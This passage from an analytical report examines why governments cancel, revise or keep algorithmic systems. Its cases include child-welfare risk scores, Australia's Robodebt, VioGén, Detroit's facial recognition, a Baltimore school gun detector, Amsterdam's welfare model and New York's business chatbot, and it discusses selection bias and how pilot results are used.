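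Secrecy may also have mattered. In Illinois, officials said publicly that the program had not flagged certain children who died, and reporters obtained thousands of scores. In Allegheny, nobody outside the agency could show that a score had harmed the Hackneys. Sealed files may therefore protect a tool from criticism when its main fault is causing needless investigations.

### Federal support since 2025

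In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) to expand states' use of technology in child welfare, including predictive analytics. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026) argued that automated scores are more accurate and consistent than questionnaires. It cited randomised trials and other studies as evidence that such tools could make children safer and reduce disparities.

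On May 28, 2026, ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilots. Assistant Secretary Alex Adams said that counties had tested promising uses and that ACF wanted to extend them to states. ACF was promoting the technology after some of its best-known uses had attracted years of criticism. It mainly cited better decisions, evidence from earlier deployments and a shortage of foster homes.

In August, ACF chose ten recipients from 21 applications: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that each gets about $600,000 for a three-year pilot. Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma were also on Eckerd's 2017 list of states using its program, so having used one contested tool evidently did not stop them from seeking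 money for another.

Some of the projects will help staff sort hotline reports, and others concern foster placements or paperwork. Indiana is developing an algorithm to match children with foster families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Nebraska will build its own system instead of relying on a vendor, partly for transparency, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). That would avoid one of the complaints about AURA, but it would also make it harder for the state to blame a contractor for a failure.

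The objections resemble those in Allegheny. The advocacy group Children's Rights warns in *The Administration's new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question* that, without strong oversight and transparency, predictive analytics could reinforce surveillance and family separation that disproportionately harm Black, Indigenous and low-income families. It also objects that the order does not fund basic support for families. Linda Spears, president of the Child Welfare League of America, told Nextgov that the tools can be useful but will not fix everything behind poor decisions, especially during a workforce crisis. Lower error rates would answer only some of these objections, because others are about what the government should fund and how closely it should watch families.

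Adams emphasised that the funded tools would support human decisions, not make them. Allegheny has said the same of its own tool since before the 2022 coverage, but this did not prevent the controversy. The grants also require recipients to train staff, involve communities and evaluate results. Allegheny did similar things voluntarily, but the comparison with New Zealand suggests that these measures will not protect a pilot that a minister or director never wanted.

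### Comparing the decisions

The table sets out the decisions in order. "Interval" is the time from the incident or coverage to the decision.

| Place | Incident or coverage | Aggregate evidence at the time | Decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2014–15 | None; the minister feared harm to children in the study | Test on 57,986 children's records, accuracy score 76% | Stop the study | None; coverage came later |
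| Los Angeles, 2016–17 | Yonatan Aguilar's death | Statewide study of SDM; AURA test with 171 correct flags and 3,829 false positives | Advice to keep SDM and wait on predictive tools | 8 months |
| Illinois, 2017 | Deaths of unflagged children, including Semaj Crosby | Over 4,100 scores of 90 or above; no published study of outcomes | Cancel | 8 months after Semaj's death |
| Los Angeles, 2021 | Several deaths, including Noah Cuatro's in 2019 | Tests on past records | Start a pilot in three offices | About 2 years |
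| Oregon, 2022 | Coverage of disparities in Allegheny | Oregon's 2019 paper on design and past data | Replace the tool with SDM | 3 weeks |
| Allegheny, 2022 onward | Coverage of disparities, then the Hackney case | Published evaluations with mixed results | Keep and revise the tool | Not applicable |
| Los Angeles, 2025–26 | None identified | Reported 23% reduction in deaths and near-deaths | Expand to all offices | Not applicable |

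Allegheny's tool survived a publicised failure, so one such failure is not always enough to end a tool. Agencies also abandon tools without such a failure, as when New Zealand stopped its study and Los Angeles gave up AURA. Illinois comes closest to a cancellation after a salient incident, but faulty data and contract problems there make it impossible to isolate the effect of the deaths.

A short interval between coverage and a decision is not good evidence that the coverage caused the decision. Oregon's interval was by far the shortest, but its replacement procedure was already written when the coverage appeared.

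The table cannot show how often incidents lead agencies to drop tools, because these cases are known largely through controversy or official reports about it. It would miss a tool that an agency quietly dropped, or one that it kept after a failure nobody reported. The ten federally funded pilots are a better group to follow, because they were selected before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could record every publicised failure, evaluation result and change of leadership among them, then compare the pilots that end with those that continue, although ten is too few to detect any but large differences.

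## Systems that were cancelled and systems that survived visible failures

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes 61 government systems that were paused or cancelled, only five of which were child-protection tools. From February to September 2020, the researchers' group, the Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and civil society organisations which cancelled systems they knew of, and searched news reports, government documents and institutions' websites for others. It then studied 12 of the systems closely and interviewed 23 people. The report came out in September 2022, but its list leaves out anything cancelled after the search ended two years earlier.

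Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America and 32 concerned policing and law. Agencies had already put 31 of the 61 into use, while another nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, although some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban.

The table gives the factors that Redden and colleagues recorded. One system can have several.

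| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
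| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

These add up to 147 factors, or about 2.4 per system. Of the 31 systems that agencies had put into use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, so at least four had both. The media had also criticised almost every system that a government body criticised. Because of this overlap, the counts cannot show how much media coverage contributed by itself.

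Some of the categories are also broader than they sound. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans, not court rulings on complaints. "Effectiveness" covers any official concern that a system was not doing its job, whether that concern came from an evaluation or from news coverage. Illinois's stated reason for ending its child-welfare program could fall into this category.

No category corresponds to a publicised failure. If every such failure led to a critical media investigation, at most 24 of the 61 decisions could have followed a failure. The true number is probably lower, because in many cases journalists were reporting that a system existed, not that it had failed. On this evidence, most cancellations did not need a publicised failure. But the list probably overstates the role of the press and campaigners, since the researchers found their cases largely through news reports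 and civil society contacts.

### Later research on abandonment

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied campaigns against algorithms instead of cancellations. They looked for public and private algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, and chose 40 for close study. Organisations had abandoned 24 of these and were still using 16.

In most of the 24 cancellations, the organisation chose to stop, and few organisations publicly explained why. Cases that courts or regulators decided took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement.

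Johnson and colleagues also compared systems that were ended quickly with those that were ended slowly. Consumer products were ended faster than systems that governments apply to people who may not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than an algorithm on which other procedures depended. In Arkansas, for example, officials had to rush to train human assessors after a court rejected the state's home-care algorithm. Media coverage was often a turning point. If these patterns hold generally, government systems should take longer to end than commercial ones, and a news story should matter most for government systems that an agency can easily do without.

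The finding about media coverage depends partly on how one interprets the order of events. Johnson and colleagues cite Oregon's child-welfare score as a case where the press played a critical role, but they do not mention that Oregon already had a replacement procedure. Other cases on their list may have similar histories that never became public.

More recent work suggests that the public record misses many of the ordinary reasons for abandoning AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC incident collection and found 91 abandoned systems, 85% of them abandoned after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and public backlash or other outside criticism to about half. Lack of money, staff or computing power contributed to only four.

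They then surveyed practitioners and got very different results. The practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Technical difficulties during development were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, limited resources in nine and ethical concerns in only three. The survey had 28 usable responses, and many of the projects ended before anyone outside could have noticed them. Still, an agency that drops a deployed system because it costs too much has little reason to announce it, so an incident database would have nothing to record.

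Failures can also stay inside an organisation without stopping a project. *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, from the University of Eastern Finland, describes nearly a year and a half of fieldwork with a team building a language-model tool for welfare claims specialists. The tool repeatedly failed to perform as promised, but the project continued. The team treated each failure as a normal step in learning, and came to argue that success depended on staff improving their AI skills. The study covers only one team, but it casts doubt on the idea that officials will act on bad performance data when they are free of press attention.

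### The selection problem

A list of cancelled systems cannot show how likely an incident is to end a system, because it leaves out systems that survived incidents. In an invented example, two countries each have 1,000 systems and each cancel 60 within two years.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a salient incident | 200 | 25 |
| Of these, cancelled | 20 (10%) | 20 (80%) |
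| Systems without an incident | 800 | 975 |
| Of these, cancelled | 40 (5%) | 40 (4%) |

In both countries, a list of only the cancelled systems would contain 60 systems, 20 of which had an incident. But nine out of ten systems survive an incident in Country A, compared with one in five in Country B.

Neither of two published figures can supply the missing percentage. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the entries they searched. But those entries include private products and minor controversies, and editors may not have updated an entry when a system ended later. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, organisations abandoned 24 of 40 systems, or 60%. But all 40 had faced calls for their abandonment, and the researchers picked well-documented cases. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so they included PredPol, a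 crime-prediction program, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

Redden and colleagues recommend that governments publish registers of their algorithms. A register would supply the missing data on systems that survived if agencies also kept retired systems on it and recorded when and why each one ended. Until such data exist, the best available method is to compare individual cases, including some that survived. The six cases below are all famous, so they are a poor sample for estimating the odds of survival but a reasonable one for asking why some systems survived and others were cancelled.

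### England's exam grades: four days

The British government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had teachers predict each student's grades and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades to fit the school's past results. When students received their A-level results on August 13, they learned that the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Students protested in the streets, and on August 17 the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

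The model limited grade inflation nationally, as Ofqual had wanted. The share of A and A* grades rose only from about 25% the year before to 28%, but it reached about 38% after the reversal. Ministers therefore accepted more grade inflation to end what they had come to see as unfairness to individuals.

This was more a reaction to many simultaneous failures than to a single one. The formula was likely to disadvantage bright students at schools with weak past results, and it did so across the country on the same morning. Nobody had to guess from one student's story whether others were affected. University places also depended on the grades, so a slow inquiry would have come too late to help most of those affected.

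The exam boards reissued the grades of everyone concerned, which Johnson and colleagues found to be rare. In most of their cases, organisations stopped using an algorithm but let its past decisions stand. The government cancelled exams again in 2021 and relied on teachers' judgment without a standardising algorithm. Ordinary exams returned in 2022.

### Australia's automated debt recovery: three years

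From 2016, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked detailed pay information, it divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme averaged the annual total of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gave an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings. The government could then demand repayment of benefits to which the person had been entitled. The same error could affect anyone with uneven earnings. Redden and colleagues point out that the people accused had to prove they owed nothing.

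By January 2017, the news was full of complaints about the scheme. Early that year, the press also reported the suicide of Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old whom debt collectors had pursued. His mother blamed the scheme. The government changed its letters and made it easier to supply evidence, but kept averaging incomes. In 2017, members of a review tribunal began setting aside individual debts because averaging did not prove that a debt existed. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so each decision helped only the person who had complained.

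The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A named victim and months of hostile coverage did not end Robodebt, although a proper examination of almost any individual case would have exposed the fault. Officials gave single failures too little weight, when each was strong evidence about hundreds of thousands of other decisions. The usual worry is that visible failures get too much weight.

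### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often made them repay their entire childcare benefits because of small mistakes. A risk model helped select which applications to check, and for a time one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was only one cause of the harm, since officials decided whom to pursue, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment.

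In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families. This official finding in favour of a small group of identifiable victims led to no general remedy. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents, and a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The tax authority had already stopped using the model when the cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to Johnson and colleagues, the government paid €30,000 to families it had falsely accused.

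People often confuse this model with SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system. Johnson and colleagues say that a Dutch court ended an algorithm that had falsely accused thousands of people, but the ruling they cite concerned SyRI. SyRI ended because the court found in February 2020 that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The campaigners who brought the case did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The other system, which had tens of thousands of victims, stayed in use until politicians intervened.

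### Spain's VioGén: revised after killings

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a partner will attack her again. An officer answers a set of questions, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. In January 2022 the software rated Lobna Hemid as low risk, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

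The New York Times reported in 2024 that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated the risk as low or negligible in 55 of the 98 killings that judicial reviewers had examined. Officers can raise the software's rating, but they accepted it about 95% of the time.

The alarming figure of 55 out of 98 is weak evidence about the software's accuracy without the number of women assessed at each level. If 85% of all assessed women were rated low or negligible, for example, a woman at one of the higher levels would have been over four times as likely to be killed as a woman at one of the lower two. The software would then be distinguishing between women at higher and lower risk, even though most of the victims were in the group that got the least protection. Extra police protection might also have prevented some killings at the higher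 levels, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were.

Johnson and colleagues include VioGén among their 40 cases. Outsiders could not run their own tests on it, so a nonprofit interviewed women by telephone about their experience of the assessment. The criticism led the interior ministry to revise the system rather than cancel it. In 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has a category for negligible risk.

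### Facial recognition in Detroit: new rules after wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched his driver's licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. His was the first such wrongful arrest to become widely known in the United States. The wrongful arrests of Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, also became public in Detroit.

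James Craig, then the city's police chief, said in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it by itself. He said this in defence of the software. The department's position was that a match is only a lead, which detectives must confirm, and Craig blamed the arrest of Williams on poor detective work. In September 2020, three months after the case made national news, the city council voted 6–3 to extend the software contract.

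The rules for using the software changed more than the software did. Williams sued, and in a June 2024 settlement the city agreed to pay $300,000 and to stop arresting people solely because of a facial recognition match. Police may no longer put someone in a photo line-up based on a match alone, and they must review past cases in which they used the software to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

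San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, before anyone had publicised a wrongful arrest. Redden and colleagues identify 13 American cities with bans, and attribute the bans to concern about bias and inaccuracy and to years of campaigning. Detroit had the best-known failures and kept its system. Across these cities, organised opposition and studies of error rates seem to have mattered more than local incidents. The studies provided aggregate performance data. Redden and colleagues single out work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found much higher error rates for women and people of colour than for white men.

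### The gun detector in Baltimore County schools

On the evening of October 20, 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a bag of Doritos as a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. The software scans images from about 7,000 school cameras. Police came with their guns drawn and handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been holding the bag.

According to the school system's timeline, reported by The Baltimore Banner, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. Safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported it to a school police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. School officials and Omnilert both said the software had worked as intended, because it is supposed to flag anything that might be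 a gun and leave the decision to people.

False alerts must greatly outnumber real ones in such a system. *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023), by the radio station WYPR, quotes an official who said staff had found three guns in county schools so far that year. Just one false alert per camera each year would give reviewers about 7,000 to cancel. The system's safety therefore depends on nobody acting on an alert after it has been cancelled, and in this case somebody did.

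The county kept the software in place. In its *October 28 2025 staff and community update*, Baltimore County Public Schools promised reminders about alerts in annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to senior safety officials. Within days, Julian Jones, the councilman who had called for a review, praised the schools and the police. He said they had shown him examples of Omnilert capturing information that helped prevent bad outcomes. The number of alerts that staff confirm and cancel in a year would have been better evidence than memorable cases, whether the original failure or the successes that officials cited in response.

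A state inspector general later investigated, and the district told The Baltimore Banner that the findings confirmed its own account. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and several officials on November 17, 2026, a year after the incident. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (2026) also lists the police department as a defendant. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), the complaint accuses school officials of deploying the software without any protocols against false alerts.

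Two days after the students sued, a district official said that all the district's schools use Omnilert, as TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports. Omnilert apologised to the students but stressed that school staff had cancelled the alert and that the inspector general had found no indication of racial bias in the system.

### What separates the systems that ended

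The table compares the six systems.

| System | Same error in many cases | Known harm | Possible substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Yes | 39% of teachers' A-level grades lowered | Teachers' grades, already collected | Withdrawn in 4 days |
| Australia's debt recovery | Yes | About 470,000 debts | Checking actual pay records | Averaging stopped after about 3 years of public complaints |
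| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, partly from the law and officials' practice | Tens of thousands of parents | Selecting cases without the model | Model dropped about 3 years after the ombudsman's report |
| VioGén | Not established | 55 of 98 reviewed killings followed a low or negligible rating | Officers' own judgment | Revised in 2025 |
| Detroit facial recognition | Yes, in how police used matches | Three well-known wrongful arrests | Other detective work | Kept, with stricter rules since 2024 |
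| Baltimore County gun detector | Not established | Four students confronted by police | Metal detectors | Kept, with staff training |

The distinction between shared and individual errors fits the outcomes fairly well. All three systems that ended had treated very large numbers of people wrongly in the same way, while the known failures of the other three were individual cases, even where a common fault caused them. Officials ought to make roughly this distinction, but nobody acted quickly on a shared error. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials had evidence of the fault years before they stopped using the systems.

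The severity of the harm does not explain which systems survived. Spain kept VioGén after failures that ended in killings, while England dropped its grading model within a week after it lowered students' grades. One reason may be that abandoning VioGén would not obviously have protected anyone. Officers would still have had to decide which women needed protection, and would have missed some of them. Dropping England's model, however, immediately restored the grades it had lowered.

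The social standing of those harmed may help to explain the speed. England's students came from every social class and had teachers, parents and universities to speak for them. The Australian and Dutch systems accused benefit claimants of owing money, which made the claimants easier to disbelieve. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) offer a little indirect support in *From Incidents to Insights*. They examined 962 AI incidents and found formal responses from those responsible to only 48. In those cases, harmed organisations tended to get a more substantive response than individual users did, such as an investigation instead of a blog post. They call this evidence tentative, and many of the incidents involve companies, not governments. Another possible explanation is that England's students all got their results at once, while the Australian and Dutch claimants received letters one at a time and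 could not easily see how many others had the same problem. We cannot separate the two explanations using these cases.

The results of legal challenges depended on what the court had to decide. The Australian case concerned whether averaged income could prove a debt at all, so the government could not continue as before once it lost. Williams challenged an arrest, and Detroit could settle by changing what officers do with a match. The Baltimore County lawsuit looks more like Detroit's, because the students complain about missing protocols, which the district could write. England's government reversed course before any court ruled.

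England could drop its grading algorithm quickly because Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file. Baltimore County had no such substitute. WYPR reported that the district had tried metal detectors in three schools and found them hard to staff and too expensive, at about $132,000 per entrance. Metal detectors can also fail. Education Week (2026) describes a Dallas student who walked through a school's metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate, which the school police blamed on human error. Even a ready substitute does not guarantee that a system will end quickly. Australian officials could have gone back to checking pay records at any time, but that would have been slower and recovered less money.

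The explanation that best fits the outcomes is that systems survived when officials could change the rules around them. In Spain, Detroit and Baltimore County, staff decided how to act on the software's output, so officials could retrain them, restrict what they did or revise their guidance. Officials could also blame staff, as Detroit's chief did with the detectives, and Baltimore County's timeline points to the principal's report. The criticism of staff was largely fair in both places, but police would probably not have pursued Williams or Allen without the software's mistake.

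This explanation is partly circular, however, because a system that survives has usually had some rule changed. Australia also tried repairs, and they kept an unlawful scheme going for nearly three more years. A better test is whether the change addresses the fault that caused the failure. Detroit's ban on arrests based on a match alone does, at least on paper. Australia's new letters to debtors did not, because the calculation behind them stayed the same. Baltimore County's reminders address the principal's mistake but do not reduce the number of false alerts, so the handling of the next one still depends on staff following the procedure.

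Six cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, because several occur together. For instance, the systems with shared errors also harmed the most people, and those with a human decision-maker in between tended to produce failures one at a time. Baltimore County will add some evidence in 2027, when its $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends and officials will have to decide whether to renew it. The students' lawsuit may still be in court then.

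## Pilot programmes and the use of trial results

In most of the cases above, officials had already committed to a system when it failed in public. A pilot is meant to come before that commitment, so its results should influence officials more and a failure should be easier to accept. Whether this happens depends partly on why they run the pilot.

### Why governments run pilots

According to Ettelt and Mays (2013), in *Department of Health policy pilots*, the official reason for piloting in England is to test in real settings whether or how a policy works before rolling it out. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, studied three English pilot programmes, covering services for older people, individual budgets for social care, and technology for monitoring patients at home. Finding out whether the policy worked was one of several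 aims. Policy makers also wanted to start implementing the policy, at the pilot sites and nationally, and they seemed to use the pilots mainly to promote what the government wanted to do.

These purposes give officials different reasons to care about a failure. In a real test, they don't know whether the system works and will accept either answer, so they can count one failure along with the successes. In a demonstration, they already believe in the system and want to show it to voters or other agencies, so a single embarrassing failure can defeat the purpose even if the error rate is low. If the aim is to build support, it matters most whom the failure upsets, and one error that turns the staff union against the system may do more damage than several that bother no one.

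Officials who see a pilot as the first stage of a rollout have a reason to give failures too little weight. They see each one as a fault to fix, as did the Finnish team that kept working on its welfare tool for nearly a year and a half. Officials can also use a pilot to put off an awkward decision. A failure may then give them an excuse to reject the system, or a reason to extend the pilot for another year.

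Officials can also change how they describe a pilot after something goes wrong. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as a source of "actionable and trusted information", according to The Star's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024). After journalists found that it gave wrong legal advice, the mayor emphasised that it was a pilot. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) had called it a pilot at the launch, but people who had been promised trusted information had little reason to expect an experiment.

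### Rare failures in small pilots

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications on nearly 1,600 cases. If a model of this kind made a disastrous error, such as leaving a family without any income, once in 5,000 cases, the chance of at least one such error in 1,600 cases would be about 27%. A pilot of that size could not measure the error rate accurately. Most such pilots would finish without a disaster and give a rate of zero, while a single disaster would give a rate of 1 in 1,600, about three times too high.

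A trial would need about 118,000 cases in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that error rate at the usual 5% significance level. At Amsterdam's pace, filling each group would take roughly two decades. If a pilot of 1,600 cases finds no such errors, the rule of three implies only that the true rate is probably below about 1 in 530.

Small pilots measure common errors much better than rare ones. With 1,600 cases, an agency can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 1.5 percentage points. But a failure that makes the news may well be rare, so public argument about the pilot can focus on a kind of error that its statistics don't measure well.

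### How often good results lead to adoption

The best evidence on whether governments follow trial results comes from outside AI. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases.

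The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, but also 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Large effects may have mattered somewhat, since adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. But each third contained only about 24 trials, so the difference is between roughly four adoptions and nine, and could be due to chance.

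The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter or message that the city already sent. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, compared with 12% of the changes that required a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia explains this gap better than the extra funding that new letters may need, because they found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Changing the wording of next year's letter is easier than adding a new letter to a city's routine. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected the evidence to influence cities' decisions more than it did.

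Politicians in Brazil were more responsive. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies in rich and poor countries.

In the other experiment, mayors received invitations to an information session at their annual convention. The session presented research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax, and officials left with a printed summary. Columbia Business School's *Making Academic Research Accessible* reports that attending made a municipality 33% more likely to be using such reminders 15 to 24 months later. Hjort and colleagues put the increase at 10 percentage points. Together, these figures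 imply that about 30% of these municipalities would have used reminders anyway and the session raised the share to about 40%.

The American and Brazilian results are compatible. Hearing about a good policy changed the behaviour of roughly one Brazilian municipality in ten, and most American cities that had tested a change still did not adopt it. Mayors also have little reason to fear a scandal over reminder letters. Officials considering an AI system have more to lose, so good results might persuade even fewer of them.

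If inertia works the same way for AI, a stand-alone tool could do well in a pilot and still not be adopted because it is not part of anyone's routine. A score shown on a screen that staff already use daily could stay in use after bad results as easily as after good ones.

### Amsterdam: stopped because of its results

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. It did not use gender, nationality or age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher proportion of applications with errors. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

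A 2022 test, which had no consequences for applicants, showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The project team then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared. The City of Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in a public register of algorithms, that the model was better than staff at choosing cases and treated most groups more equally.

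The live pilot in 2023 did not confirm this. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

Part of this was probably easy to fix. The cutoff for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The gap between men and women may also have been partly chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

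The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. No applicant's case had become a scandal at that point. According to the Pulitzer Center, Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have rightly criticised him.

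The decision therefore rested on measured results, but fear of blame seems to have affected how much bias Groot Wassink would tolerate. The Dutch childcare scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, but cost does not seem to have been decisive.

The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot. It is unclear how the two compared during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the old process also meant choosing a biased system.

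Better results might not have satisfied the critics. In March 2022, before the first bias test, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to abandon the project. Its members argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The city ended the project because of the pilot's results, without resolving these objections.

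### New York: kept after the failures, dropped by a new mayor

On March 29, 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published wrong answers they had obtained from New York's chatbot. The chatbot had told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that earlier in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department helped to launch the chatbot, had said on a panel that government could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time".

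The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it and told reporters that "you can't stay in a lab forever", according to StateScoop. Officials added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it still answered yes. In March 2025, a year after the chatbot's failures were exposed, the city expanded it to cover general government services.

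Better performance data became available only at the end of 2025. The city's technology office said that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller objected in its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked, which was larger. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. People asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August. If the August rates held in both months, between about 160 and 330 questions did not get an accurate answer.

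The two sides disagreed in the same way about user ratings. Of the 70 people who rated an answer, 50 gave it a thumbs down. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the technology office added everyone who had not voted to the total and got about 2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of satisfaction, because people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed and those who don't may simply have left.

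The technology office also told the auditors that it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing, although it had by then been public for more than two years. A pilot with no end date cannot inform a decision on wider use, but officials can still use the beta label to explain any mistake.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York City in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. Later that month he called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save about half a million dollars. That is about 0.004% of the gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that it could not make much difference. His spokeswoman said a member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the 2024 reporting, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot was offline by February 4.

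The change of government was probably decisive, since the previous mayor had kept the chatbot for the 21 months he remained in office after the failures became public. The stated reason for ending it was cost, but the cost was small. The reporting gave the new mayor an easy example of his predecessor's waste, but it did not end the chatbot by itself. All this happened just within the two years in which Birkland looks for an event's effects. A study with a one-year limit would have found no effect.

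The chatbot's failure does not seem to have turned the new administration against AI in general. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the city kept other AI systems and is expanding a pilot of traffic sensors. If algorithmic transference occurred, it was not strong enough to prevent either decision.

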